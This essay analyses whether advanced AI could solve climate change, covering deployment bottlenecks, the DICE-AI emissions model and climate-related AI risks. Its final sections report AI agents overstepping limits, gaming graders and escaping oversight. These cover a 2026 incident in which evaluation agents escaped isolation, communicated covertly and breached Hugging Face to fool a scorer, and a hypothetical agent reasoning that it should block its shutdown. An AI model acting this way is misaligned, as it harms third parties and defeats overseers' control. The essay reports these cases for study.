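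Demonstration means building a large plant to find out whether the technology works outside the laboratory. AI can improve the design and simulate many failures in advance, which should prevent some expensive mistakes. But someone still has to risk the money, and the plant has to run long enough for lenders to trust it. The IEA reports that several pioneering projects in low-emission steel and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air have needed emergency funding or job cuts to cope with higher costs and uncertain policy. Only 3 percent of the technologies in the agency's clean energy guide moved up two steps of maturity in five years, according to its *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026).

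The same commentary suggests that many technologies get stuck after they are ready to sell. Of the 640 technologies in the guide, almost 400 are tracked before the commercial stage, and around 40 percent of these have moved up at least one step since 2020. Only 20 percent of the technologies that were already commercially available in 2020 have made further progress. About 115 are now on the market but not in real use, and almost 80 of those have been available for more than five years. The steps vary in size, so the 40 and 20 percent figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a shortage of ideas doesn't easily explain the backlog.

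Polluters have little incentive to buy carbon capture equipment. Rules meant to protect the electricity supply make grid companies wary of unfamiliar technology. When a landlord pays for insulation, the tenant may get the savings. AI could design better insulation or draft better rules, but someone would still have to pay for the insulation or pass the rules.

### A worked example

Faster research shortens the time to deploy a technology only modestly when demonstration and construction take most of that time. Suppose a technology needs 5 years of research, 5 years of demonstration and 20 years of construction. If AI made research ten times faster, the total would fall by 15 percent, from 30 years to 25.5, and even instant research would leave 25 years.

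The estimate changes a lot if AI also speeds up construction. Amodei's imagined AI could control existing robots and perhaps design new ones, and these robots might make panels, lay cables or assemble reactors. If construction took half as long, the total would fall to 15.5 years.

Emissions start falling as soon as construction begins, so that date matters as well as the finishing date. Suppose the technology replaces a source that emits one unit of carbon dioxide a year. Emissions continue at the full rate during research and demonstration, then fall in a straight line to zero during construction.

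| What AI speeds up | Research, years | Demonstration, years | Construction, years | Total, years | Emissions, units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Research, tenfold | 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 25.5 | 15.5 |
| Construction, twofold | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Both of these | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Both, and demonstration twofold | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 13 | 8 |

Sceptics who look only at the finishing date underrate faster research. It shortens the project by only 15 percent but cuts emissions by 22.5 percent (last column), because the years it saves come at the start, when emissions are highest. Doubling the speed of construction saves more than twice as many years but prevents only slightly more carbon dioxide emissions.

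The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that nothing else cuts the emissions in the meantime. It also leaves out political choice. If a government spends ten years arguing over whether to allow the technology, every row gains ten years and ten units of emissions. Faster research would then remove 4.5 of the 30 units, or 15 percent.

Robots would face their own obstacles. Someone has to manufacture them and supply them with materials and power, and people would still need permission to dig a trench even if a robot could dig it overnight. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many such limits over time, though physical laws will remain. That seems plausible for factories that make identical parts, but less so for a power line that crosses several hundred properties.

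### Is it a willpower problem?

Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, grants the optimists' premise that superintelligence can be built. He imagines people switching it on in 2035, after spending $15 trillion, and asking how to live longer and more prosperous lives. It tells them to decarbonize immediately. When they ask how, it replies that they have had the roadmap since the early 2020s and that carrying it out takes more than $6 trillion of investment a year. It adds that the job is now harder because they expanded fossil fuel production to power the data centres, ran up huge debts and waited.

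Friedman concludes that the technology companies treat climate change as an information problem when it is a "willpower problem". He would start with a large-scale modernisation of the US electrical grid and a broad carbon tax, with the revenue going into clean-energy dividends. He points out that, without superintelligence, Uruguay runs its grid almost entirely on renewables and China is building twice as much solar and wind capacity as all other countries combined.

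The scene works as satire, but Friedman wrote the oracle's lines and gave it nothing new to offer. A real oracle might know how to make cheap clean steel, which the roadmap doesn't yet provide. His point is stronger for the next decade or so, when almost all the emissions cuts can come from existing tools.

The money also matters less than the scene implies, because the entire $15 trillion would cover only two and a half years of the investment the oracle calls for. Cancelling the machine would therefore not pay for a clean economy. Friedman also admits that American politics makes both of his remedies difficult, which is close to Schmidt's reason for betting on AI. Friedman shows that a machine cannot supply political will, but he doesn't show that it will come from anywhere else.

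James Temple of MIT Technology Review made a similar objection soon after Altman's essay appeared (Temple, 2024). He wrote that nobody is in a position to promise "fixing the climate" and that the promise rests on a misunderstanding of the nature of the problem.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter on Stellenbosch University's website, makes the most systematic sceptical case. It argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so a system that excels at some tasks may still lack the abilities needed to address climate change. A system with every possible ability could perhaps solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing power and time that its answer would come too late. A less capable system is more likely, but it might be too limited to find the answer.

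Problems like climate change persist partly because many people and organisations act in their own short-term interest. Solving them takes coordination, which means somebody has to persuade those people and organisations to act differently. The draft says a solution would have to be effective, morally acceptable to everyone, and feasible with limited time and resources. It says a superintelligence might find a cheap and easy solution, but that there is a significant chance it would not. It concludes that making climate change worse in pursuit of superintelligence is an unacceptable gamble.

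The doubts about AI's abilities are weaker than the coordination argument, because they rest on research published up to 2024 and AI has improved a great deal since then. The coordination argument would apply to a machine of any intelligence. But "morally acceptable to all" is too strict a test, since no carbon tax or wind farm has ever met it. The draft also warns that trying to build superintelligence could cause human extinction through climate change, but it doesn't estimate how much warming the attempt would cause.

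### Can low prices get round politics?

Optimists reasonably reply that cutting emissions takes willpower because it costs money and disrupts people's lives. If clean energy became cheap enough, people would buy it even if they didn't care about the climate, and politics would matter much less.

Solar power is the best test of this reply, because its price fell. Solar panels, wind turbines and lithium-ion batteries began their development after the oil crisis of the 1970s, according to the IEA's commentary. Today around 80 percent of the world's solar and wind generation costs less than coal or gas power over a plant's lifetime, according to the IEA's *Despite headwinds, the markets for clean energy technologies and fuels are expanding*. The IEA's *Deployment of clean energy technologies, materials and fuels* links a 75 percent drop in battery prices since 2015 to electric cars reaching about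 a quarter of car sales in 2025. Many of those buyers presumably considered running costs.

But solar power didn't become cheap through research alone. The IEA credits its modular design and mass manufacturing, and says that policy drove the market before low costs did. It also finds that the costs of energy technologies generally fall fastest after they go on sale, as manufacturers improve their processes and learn what customers want. Solar power therefore needed political support to become cheap enough to sell without it. AI might change that order by finding designs that are cheap from the start, or by working out in simulation what manufacturers used to learn by trial and error, though solar power is not an example of this.

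Low prices also haven't been enough to bring total emissions down. The IEA's *Gap between ambition and progress underscores need for stronger, targeted international collaboration* reports that the world added a record 800 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, but carbon dioxide emissions from energy still rose slightly. Renewables and nuclear power met nearly 60 percent of the growth in demand, and fossil fuels met the rest.

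Part of the difficulty is that a lifetime cost includes construction, which the owner of an existing coal plant has already paid for. New solar power therefore has to compete with the much lower cost of keeping the old plant running. It also needs storage or backup at night. AI could help with both problems by making panels and batteries even cheaper. But as prices fall, the owners of coal plants stand to lose more money and may lobby harder for protection.

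Politics can still slow down a cheap technology. In 2025, the IEA lowered its forecast for the growth of renewable power through 2030 by 5 percent because of changes in policy and regulation. The cut was small even though governments had become less helpful, which suggests that a low enough price offers some protection against politics.

The argument is much weaker for technologies that only clean up emissions. A solar panel produces electricity that people want anyway, but carbon capture adds to a cement plant's costs without improving the cement. The IEA expects cement plants with carbon capture to cost significantly more than ordinary ones in most regions over the next decade. AI might narrow the difference, but capturing the carbon will nearly always cost more than releasing it unless someone charges for emissions or buys the captured gas. Removing carbon dioxide from the air has the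 same problem, because whoever pays for it gets only a small part of a benefit shared by the whole world.

A lower price would still make the political decision easier. At an illustrative $500 a tonne, removing a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would cost $500 billion. At $50 a tonne it would cost $50 billion, which a few rich governments might be willing to pay. So Amodei seems about right that better technology would make "many" of the objections moot, though not all of them.

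Fusion may not arrive soon enough to test any of this. The IEA thinks that fusion and other early-stage technologies are unlikely to win significant market shares within a decade, though they could be worth trillions of dollars by mid-century if they succeed. It also says that AI's real-world effect on energy innovation "remains to be seen". An optimist can answer that these judgments reflect the past pace of technological development, which AI is meant to change. But that answer is more convincing for research than for demonstration and construction, which fusion still has to go through.

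### Should AI overcome political resistance?

If prices don't settle the matter and many voters still say no, a sufficiently capable AI might be able to change the outcome. It would have to persuade voters or override them, so it matters whether we would want it to do either.

Altman and Amodei, who both head AI companies, oppose handing control to AI. Altman said in Abu Dhabi that there "should not be a handoff to AI" and that it must remain a tool that serves people. Amodei doubts that governments will hand economic policy over to AI, and thinks they shouldn't. He also writes that he doesn't think it is ethically okay to coerce people who turn down the benefits of AI.

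Amodei also says that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get things done. If he is right, a safe system would accept a legislature's vote against its climate plan, however good the plan was. Anyone who expects superintelligence to fix the climate despite political opposition is therefore counting on behaviour that safety research is trying to prevent.

If an AI system is merely obedient, the danger comes from its users. A government could order the system to suppress opposition to climate policy. Some people might accept this if they thought the alternative was catastrophe. But the government would still have that power after emissions had fallen, and nothing would oblige it to keep using the power for the climate.

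Persuasion is harder to judge, because ordinary politics is largely persuasion. Few people would object to an AI that explained a carbon tax clearly, answered questions honestly and disclosed who was funding the AI. Persuasion becomes objectionable when the AI exploits people's fears, tailors lies to each voter or hides who is behind the message. Amodei expects AI to enable much better propaganda and surveillance, and says it can help both the "good guys" and the "bad guys". An oil company could buy the same persuasive skill as a climate campaign, so there is no particular reason to expect the climate campaign to win.

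Some people resist climate policy because they haven't understood it, and better explanations might help them. But a coal miner who expects to lose a job may understand the policy perfectly well. AI could also help by working out who would lose from a policy and what compensation they might accept, or by finding terms for an agreement that each country would prefer to no agreement. Skilled negotiators already do this work, and more of it might get some stalled policies through, though the people affected could still turn the offer down.

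## Would the growth that AI brings raise emissions?

If AI speeds up research, it will probably speed up economic growth too, and a bigger economy usually uses more energy. An estimate of AI's effect on the climate therefore has to include this growth as well as data centres and AI's applications. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, the 2026 preprint that models AI, the economy and the climate together, distinguishes three effects, following an earlier review that Rolnick co-wrote.

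AI can affect emissions in three ways. The first is through computing, because data centres use electricity and manufacturers use energy to make the chips. The second is through what people do with AI in the short term, which can cut emissions (a truck takes a shorter route) or raise them (an oil company finds a new field). The third is through changes to the whole economy. AI may raise incomes, so that people buy more of everything, or cause rebound effects that cancel part of the savings.

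The effect on the whole economy is the hardest to measure, and it could well be larger than the short-term savings.

### How much energy does AI use now?

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.5 percent of world demand, and will use about 950 in 2030, or about 3 percent, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. These figures include data centres that do ordinary work such as hosting websites. Electricity use is growing faster at data centres that specialise in AI. It rose by 50 percent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

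That growth came despite gains in efficiency. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a 50 percent rise in electricity use would power about 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. But people have also moved to harder tasks. Generating video, or having an AI agent work through a long job, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

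The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about 2 percent of the emissions from generating electricity. Its 2025 report estimated that existing AI applications could cut emissions by much more, around 5 percent of all energy-related emissions in 2035, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). But Stern and colleagues allow for data centre emissions at least four times the IEA's figure, which would cancel out roughly all of those savings.

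The effect on emissions depends largely on where the power comes from. In the IEA's full analysis, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) report that technology companies signed around 40 percent of the world's corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. But 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas plants may be running at data centre sites by 2030, mostly in the United States, where developers face long waits for a grid connection.

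### How the DICE-AI model works

An integrated assessment model links the economy, emissions, warming and climate damage. One of the best known is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus developed. In DICE, capital and labour produce the world's output. Production releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and the warming destroys part of later output (3.1 percent at 3°C of warming and 7 percent at 4.5°C). In each five-year period, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, investment and emission cuts. The planner tries to maximise people's well-being over time, and in DICE that well-being depends only on how much they consume.

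In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Huiying Ye, Richard Tol and Fangzhi Wang built DICE-AI by adding an AI industry, with its own capital and workers, to the DICE climate-economy model. As this industry produces more, productivity grows faster in the rest of the economy, but each further gain is more difficult because good ideas get harder to find. AI also automates tasks, so production relies more on machines and less on labour.

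DICE-AI calculates emissions from the amount of capital in use. Before any deliberate emission cuts, they equal

(1 − s) × (c × K + c_AI × K_AI)

Here K is ordinary capital, K_AI is AI capital, and each c is the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of that capital. The carbon intensity of AI capital starts at about 0.23 kilograms per dollar, which is higher than for ordinary capital because data centres use a lot of energy. It falls faster than carbon intensity in the rest of the economy until 2050, then at the same rate. The share of emissions that AI applications save, s, rises as the AI industry grows but cannot exceed 10 percent. The researchers set how fast this share rises so that AI would save 3 billion tonnes in 2035, roughly midway between the IEA's estimate and that of Stern and colleagues.

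In the model, AI also reduces climate damage by helping people adapt. Unlimited AI capital would prevent 42 percent of the damage, and the model reaches half of that effect by 2050. The researchers got the 42 percent figure by assuming that unlimited AI would halve the damage in suitable areas such as farming and health. They acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence yet for how much AI can reduce climate impacts.

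The researchers ran the model with two rates of growth, because economists disagree widely about what AI will do for the economy. In the modest case, AI resembles earlier information technology, and output per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year in the second half of the century. Without AI, growth would slow to 1.8 percent by 2100. In the fast case, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1 percent in 2100. They based the fast case on three past industrial revolutions, each of which roughly doubled the growth rate or raised it somewhat more.

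At 4.1 percent a year, incomes double about every 17 years. That would be extraordinary for the whole world, but some people expect much faster growth from superintelligence, so the fast case is not an upper limit.

### What happens if climate policy stays weak?

The main results assume an average world carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020, rising by 2.5 percent a year to only about $43 by 2100. The table shows where emissions in 2100 come from. The savings row is the difference between the total and the other rows.

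| Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes a year | Modest growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Added by computing | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Added by wider economic growth | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Saved by AI applications | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Total with AI | 76.2 | 111.1 |

AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the modest case and 0.8°C in the fast case, which brings the total to 4.2°C. In both cases, AI applications cut the emissions they apply to by about a tenth, which is essentially the 10 percent cap.

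Computing adds less than wider growth in the modest case but almost twice as much in the fast case. The fast-case figure for computing, 40.4 billion tonnes, is the least believable number in the table. It would mean that the AI industry alone emitted more than the whole world did by burning fuel in 2024. If all of it came from electricity as dirty as the world average around 2020, data centres would use nearly three times as much electricity as the whole world does today. Some of the emissions would come from making chips and buildings, which lowers the implied electricity use, but grids should also be much cleaner by 2100, which raises it.

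The number is so high because DICE-AI has no separate energy sector. In the model, each dollar of AI capital produces a set amount of emissions, whether its power comes from a coal plant or a solar farm. After 2050 that amount falls no faster than it does for the rest of the economy, even though data centres run on electricity, which is one of the easier kinds of energy to clean up. In the sensitivity analysis, the rate at which AI capital becomes cleaner affects warming in the fast case more than any other AI-related assumption.

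### Does growth really add that much?

The IEA's estimate of how much AI-driven growth would raise energy demand is much smaller. Faster growth would raise the world's energy use in 2035 by 1 to 4 percent, depending on how widely people adopt AI. Energy use rises less than output because most of the extra growth happens in rich countries and in services that rely on knowledge. A law firm that does twice as much business with AI doesn't need twice as much heating. The agency concludes that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

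DICE-AI finds the opposite relationship. In its modest case, AI raises output per person by about 14 percent in 2100, before climate damage, but wider economic growth raises emissions by 21 percent. Emissions rise more than output because AI makes production rely more on capital, and in the model a dollar of capital emits as much in a law office as in a steel mill.

The IEA's approach seems more realistic for the next decade, since today's AI mostly does office work. But its estimate stops in 2035, long before most of the growth in DICE-AI. If AI later runs factories full of robots, it could well increase the use of energy and materials much more than it does in an office. It is therefore fairly certain that growth from AI would raise emissions when climate policy is weak, but the size of the increase in 2100 is little more than a guess.

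### What does a carbon tax change?

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* measures the climate cost of AI by comparing each case with a hypothetical world in which AI brings all its economic and adaptation benefits but temperatures follow the path in the original DICE model. It expresses the difference as a permanent loss of consumption.

Under weak policy, the loss is 1.59 percent in the modest case and 23.24 percent in the fast case. An optimal carbon tax, the one that makes people best off in the model, reduces these losses to 0.28 and 0.99 percent. All four figures include AI-assisted adaptation, so the improvement comes from the tax. Adaptation alone does much less than the tax. In the fast case, it reduces the loss from 25.73 to 23.24 percent, while the tax alone reduces it to 2.47 percent.

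In both cases the optimal tax is $105 a tonne in 2050, about eight times the price under weak policy. By 2100 it reaches $291 in the modest case and $557 in the fast case.

But even with the optimal tax, warming reaches 3.3°C this century in the fast case, compared with 2.6°C with the tax but no AI. The planner cuts emissions to zero by 2100, which would not happen without AI. It also starts with a lower tax and delays some of the early cuts, probably because AI is expected to make future people much richer and better protected. Holding warming to 2°C would require far stronger action. The model's cost of carbon in 2050 would then be $677 a tonne with fast growth, compared with $226 with modest growth and $222 without AI.

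In this model, AI adds to warming even with good policy. People are still better off, because the tax keeps the damage small relative to the economic gains.

### Would AI still be worth having?

In the main results, AI's benefits exceed the climate losses even under weak policy. Those losses cancel about a fifth of the benefit in the modest case and about a quarter in the fast case. Someone who wants to build AI quickly could fairly quote this result, despite the preprint's title. But it depends heavily on how much harm warming does and how much weight we give to people in the future, and the appendices test several alternative assumptions.

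| Assumption | Share of AI's benefit lost, modest growth | Share of AI's benefit lost, fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Main results | 21% | 27% |
| Warming does less damage | 5% | 25% |
| Warming slows economic growth itself | 106% | 45% |
| Future people count for more | 32% | 45% |

These figures assume weak climate policy and include AI-assisted adaptation. In the main results, a warmer year destroys part of that year's output. In the third row, 3°C of warming instead lowers the yearly growth rate by about 0.6 percentage points, so the losses build up over time. In the modest case, they cancel out all the gains from AI. The last row gives more weight to the welfare of later generations by using the discount rate from an earlier climate review by Stern.

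Economists haven't settled whether warming permanently slows growth, so nobody can rule out the 106 percent figure. With an optimal carbon tax, the same damage assumption leaves a loss of only 8 percent. The case for a carbon price therefore depends much less on these disputes than the case for AI under weak policy does.

The preprint's 2,000 random simulations leave out most of this uncertainty. They vary how much AI helps with adaptation, how quickly AI capital becomes cleaner, and the savings from applications. Within each growth case, they hold the growth assumptions, the damage from warming and the discount rate fixed.

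### What if AI makes clean energy cheap?

The breakthrough that Altman and Amodei hope for is almost absent from DICE-AI. In the model, AI can cut emissions by up to 10 percent at no extra cost, but it doesn't make further cuts any cheaper. The researchers drew on two main estimates to choose how much AI would save, and one of them, the IEA's, leaves out breakthroughs. Their finding that AI raises emissions is therefore not evidence that AI won't invent cheap fusion or a much better battery.

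Even a breakthrough that doubled the maximum saving to 20 percent would leave emissions in 2100 at about 68 billion tonnes in the modest case and 99 billion in the fast one, if nothing else changed. Both are above the 61.8 billion tonnes without AI. The researchers calculate that AI would have to cut the economy's carbon intensity (its emissions per unit of output) by around 28 percent in the modest case and 90 percent in the fast case to break even.

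For 2050, they compare the smaller cut to going from Cambodia's carbon intensity to Greece's, and the larger one to going from Pakistan's to Sweden's. They call the larger cut likely unrealistic, but note that Sweden, which has an effective carbon tax, took 26 years to achieve a comparable decline, and 2100 is much further away than that. The 90 percent figure may also overstate the cut needed at the end of the century. According to the emissions table, a cut of about half would be enough in 2100 itself, so the higher figure presumably reflects earlier years or feedbacks within the model.

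A 28 percent cut is easy to imagine if AI makes clean power and storage much cheaper. In the modest case, AI would then reduce emissions instead of raising them, even without a strong carbon price. The fast case would need something closer to replacing the world's energy system, which would again face the problems of construction, existing coal plants and politics.

DICE-AI also leaves out companies' use of AI to make oil and gas cheaper to produce, which would make matters worse. It includes only applications that save carbon. Better technology could lower the price of both clean and dirty energy, and without a carbon price the effect on emissions would depend on which price fell faster.

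### Does safe AI need a carbon price?

In DICE-AI, people keep control of AI, and it does the work its owners want. Under weak climate policy, it still raises emissions in 2100 by 23 percent in the modest case and 80 percent in the fast case. Solving alignment would not prevent the increase, because most users intend to make or sell something, and an aligned AI would help them do it. Solving safety first could protect people from a dangerous system and still leave them with a warmer planet once a safe one arrived.

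The model doesn't include the risk of an AI catastrophe, so we can't use it to decide whether to wait for safety. But it does weaken one reason for hurrying. If AI mainly brings general economic growth and arrives before strong climate policy, getting it sooner will probably mean more warming. The climate argument for speed holds only if AI makes clean energy cheaper faster than it grows the economy.

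Governments don't have to settle that question before they put a price on carbon. In Mila's *Is AI good or bad for the climate?*, Rolnick says that "AI for Good" can't just mean adding helpful uses to business as usual. He wants people to shape every use of AI, and a carbon price would affect many uses that no AI laboratory thinks of as climate work. Suppose a company asks a perfectly aligned system to find the cheapest power for a new data centre. If gas is cheapest, the system will recommend gas. A high enough carbon price would change that recommendation without anyone modifying the system.

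## What could go wrong if an unsafe AI system were given climate work?

A carbon price can steer an AI system that does what its users ask, but it offers little protection against one that pursues the wrong goal, resists correction, breaks down or helps a criminal. Faults, break-ins and misuse can happen with today's AI, and badly stated goals are already common. But only a far more capable system could cause a global disaster by pursuing a badly stated goal, or by gathering resources and resisting correction.

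### A goal that leaves something out

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell imagines people asking an AI system to reverse ocean acidification, which happens when seawater absorbs carbon dioxide. They don't tell it to preserve the oxygen in the atmosphere. According to the book-summary site Aibrary, the system devises a catalyst that works perfectly but uses up a quarter of that oxygen, and people suffocate en masse.

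The example probably overstates the effects of losing a quarter of the oxygen. People at sea level would have about as much oxygen as people now have at 2,400 metres, which is lower than Bogotá. Very high cities such as La Paz would probably become uninhabitable, and the effects on other species are very uncertain. But if a system gives oxygen no weight, nothing in its objective would limit the loss to a quarter.

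An incomplete goal becomes more dangerous as the system pursuing it becomes more powerful. Suppose a planning system divides land between food crops and trees, and its score counts only the carbon stored in the land. If trees store more carbon than crops, every hectare it takes from food raises the score, so the highest-scoring plan grows no food. The system would do little harm if it controlled five hectares, but it would cause a famine if it controlled all the world's farmland. Reserving some land for food would fix that mistake, but the system would then take land from whatever else the score leaves out, such as wetlands.

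Russell made a similar point about his climate control system in a radio interview, as Wells reports in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?*. If its makers banned every plan that kills people, it might persuade people to have fewer children instead, and humanity would still disappear.

Narrow AI has a mild form of this problem. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning* explains that developers train an image classifier to make as few errors as possible on a particular set of labelled images, although they want it to classify any image correctly. Similarly, a flood model trained to minimise its average error could do well on thousands of ordinary days and badly on the rare days when it floods. People could die as a result, but the model couldn't stop its developers from retraining it.

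### An agent that resists correction

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell argues that almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to gather resources and keep itself running. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, objects that machines won't have a drive for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that nobody has to build it in, because a machine can't achieve its goal once it's switched off.

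Suppose an agent has 25 years to cut a country's emissions to zero. It has a 90 percent chance of succeeding if it keeps running, but there is a 20 percent chance that a new government will switch it off first. Its chance of success is therefore 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. Blocking the shutdown would raise that to 90 percent, as long as it didn't harm the plan. An agent whose only goal is cutting emissions would therefore be more likely to succeed if voters couldn't change its instructions. Extra money, computing power and political influence would also help with almost any plan it chose.

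This calculation assumes an agent that pursues a fixed goal perfectly, and no existing system does that. Developers also train systems to accept correction, and an agent with an hour-long task has less to gain from resisting it than one with a 25-year plan. To resist successfully, an agent would have to plan far ahead, predict what its operators will do and have enough access to stop them. A methane detector can do none of this, so this failure could occur in full only with advanced AI.

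### Faults and break-ins on the grid

Power grids can fail without any AI. In August 2003, a software fault disabled the alarms at an Ohio utility, so its operators didn't see problems developing on their lines. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine.

AI could add to these risks when it controls equipment rather than only making forecasts. If one company's software managed a million home batteries, each able to deliver 5 kilowatts, it would control 5 gigawatts, about as much power as five large nuclear reactors supply. A faulty update or an intruder could switch off all the batteries in the same second. Owners running their own batteries would also make many mistakes, but at different times.

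Human approval, the safeguard in the contrail trial, would be too slow here. A dispatcher has time to compare two flight plans, but a grid has to correct a sudden imbalance within seconds. Engineers can instead limit how much power one program controls, install protective devices that the program can't override, and keep a way to run the grid without AI. That last precaution may be hard to maintain, because operators lose skills they rarely use. But existing grid software also fails, and a good AI controller might well prevent more blackouts than it caused.

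### Climate tools in the wrong hands

Climate researchers want to design crops that survive heat, microbes that produce less methane, and cheap proteins that could replace meat. To do so, they need to predict how changing an organism's genes will change what it does. Someone who wanted to make a disease more dangerous would need the same kind of prediction. Amodei counts bioterrorism and cyberattacks among the serious risks of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*.

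Aligning an AI system with its user's wishes doesn't prevent harm if the user intends it. Even a narrow AI tool that could only design organisms could be misused. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill to produce the organism, and advanced AI would be more dangerous than a narrow tool mainly because it could help with more of this work. Developers can check who is using a tool and refuse the riskiest requests, though they will sometimes turn away a legitimate climate researcher.

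Software has the same problem. A utility might use AI to find weaknesses in its control systems so it can repair them, but an intruder could use similar AI to find them first.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with fine particles that aircraft release high in the atmosphere. Nobody does this on a large scale. If a government did, it would have to keep deciding how much to release and where, and it would be natural to let software adjust the releases in response to temperature measurements. Climate modellers already use simple versions of such software in simulations.

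The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, but the carbon dioxide stays. If the releases stopped while the particles were offsetting 1°C of warming, much of that warming could return within about a decade, several times faster than the recent rate of roughly a quarter of a degree per decade. Farmers and wildlife would have little time to adapt.

The controller would have to fail for many months to cause this. If it crashed for only a week, the particles already in the air would keep reflecting sunlight while engineers repaired it. A failure could last for months if an intruder did serious damage, if countries fought over who controlled the system, or if nobody remembered how to run it without the software.

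The controller could do harm without malfunctioning if its goal were incomplete. If its only target were the global average temperature, it could meet it by cooling one hemisphere more than the other, which can shift tropical rains. Farmers in the Sahel could lose their rainy season even though all the control panel readings looked normal.

Switching off is the safe choice with most AI systems, but switching off one that controls solar geoengineering could cause rapid warming. Operators would therefore be reluctant to do it even if the system was misbehaving. A simple program could create the same problem, but a more advanced AI that resisted correction would be much harder to replace.

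### Wouldn't an intelligent system know what we meant?

The standard objection to Russell's examples is that a system clever enough to transform the oceans would also know that people want to be able to breathe. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that a program couldn't be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replies that the program may understand those problems, but if its goal gives them no weight, it has no reason to avoid them.

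The objection is stronger now than when Russell answered it in 2019. He was thinking of machines that pursue a fixed objective, but today's language models first learn from vast amounts of human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher, says this gives them a fairly innate understanding of human values, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. If that is right, developers can train a system to act on what it already understands instead of listing everything people care about.

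Training rewards an AI system for getting high scores. The system can get them by doing what the user meant or by fooling the grader, and training reinforces whichever works. Paul Christiano co-invented a key training technique behind ChatGPT and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his Hinton Lectures in November 2026, speaking only for himself, he argued that current training produces models that increasingly cheat and lie to score well. When developers penalise cheating, he says, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

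### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. It intended to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet, but they found ways to communicate, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behavior of AI agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

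Many of these agents had tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating. But they believed an automated scorer would check how they had found the answers, and most joined the attack to learn how to fool it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

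This is the best evidence so far that a system can understand its instructions and still not follow them. One agent noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the test target. Another wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited the agents' actions, and that none of the agents tried to alert a human.

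The incident also provides some evidence of resource gathering. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as looking for information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as also having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials. Some agents, however, ended their own runs, or risked doing so, to get information for the others. This is consistent with Russell's view that survival matters to a machine only as a means to its goal. But the agents were now partly serving a goal that had come from one another rather than from OpenAI.

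Wijk and colleagues had no time to check those classifications in detail. They relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. The same model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses in its public products. OpenAI later found that running the model with the standard ChatGPT setup could make it over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. It also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made both estimates itself, after it knew what to look for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, including one in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent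 using an unauthorised message board.

Amodei said similar but smaller incidents had occurred across the industry, including at his own company, Hindustan Times reports. He wants AI companies to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check safety practices and investigate such incidents.

Climate work could easily create the same pressure. Suppose a utility tells an agent to cut emissions by a tenth this year without spending any money. The agent ought to report that it can't be done. An agent that behaved like the ones in July might try to alter the emissions records instead.

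### Was it an attempt to take over?

Nothing in the published findings shows that the agents intended to take power from people. OpenAI said the agents had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the evaluation. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). When agents reasoned about tampering with their records in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

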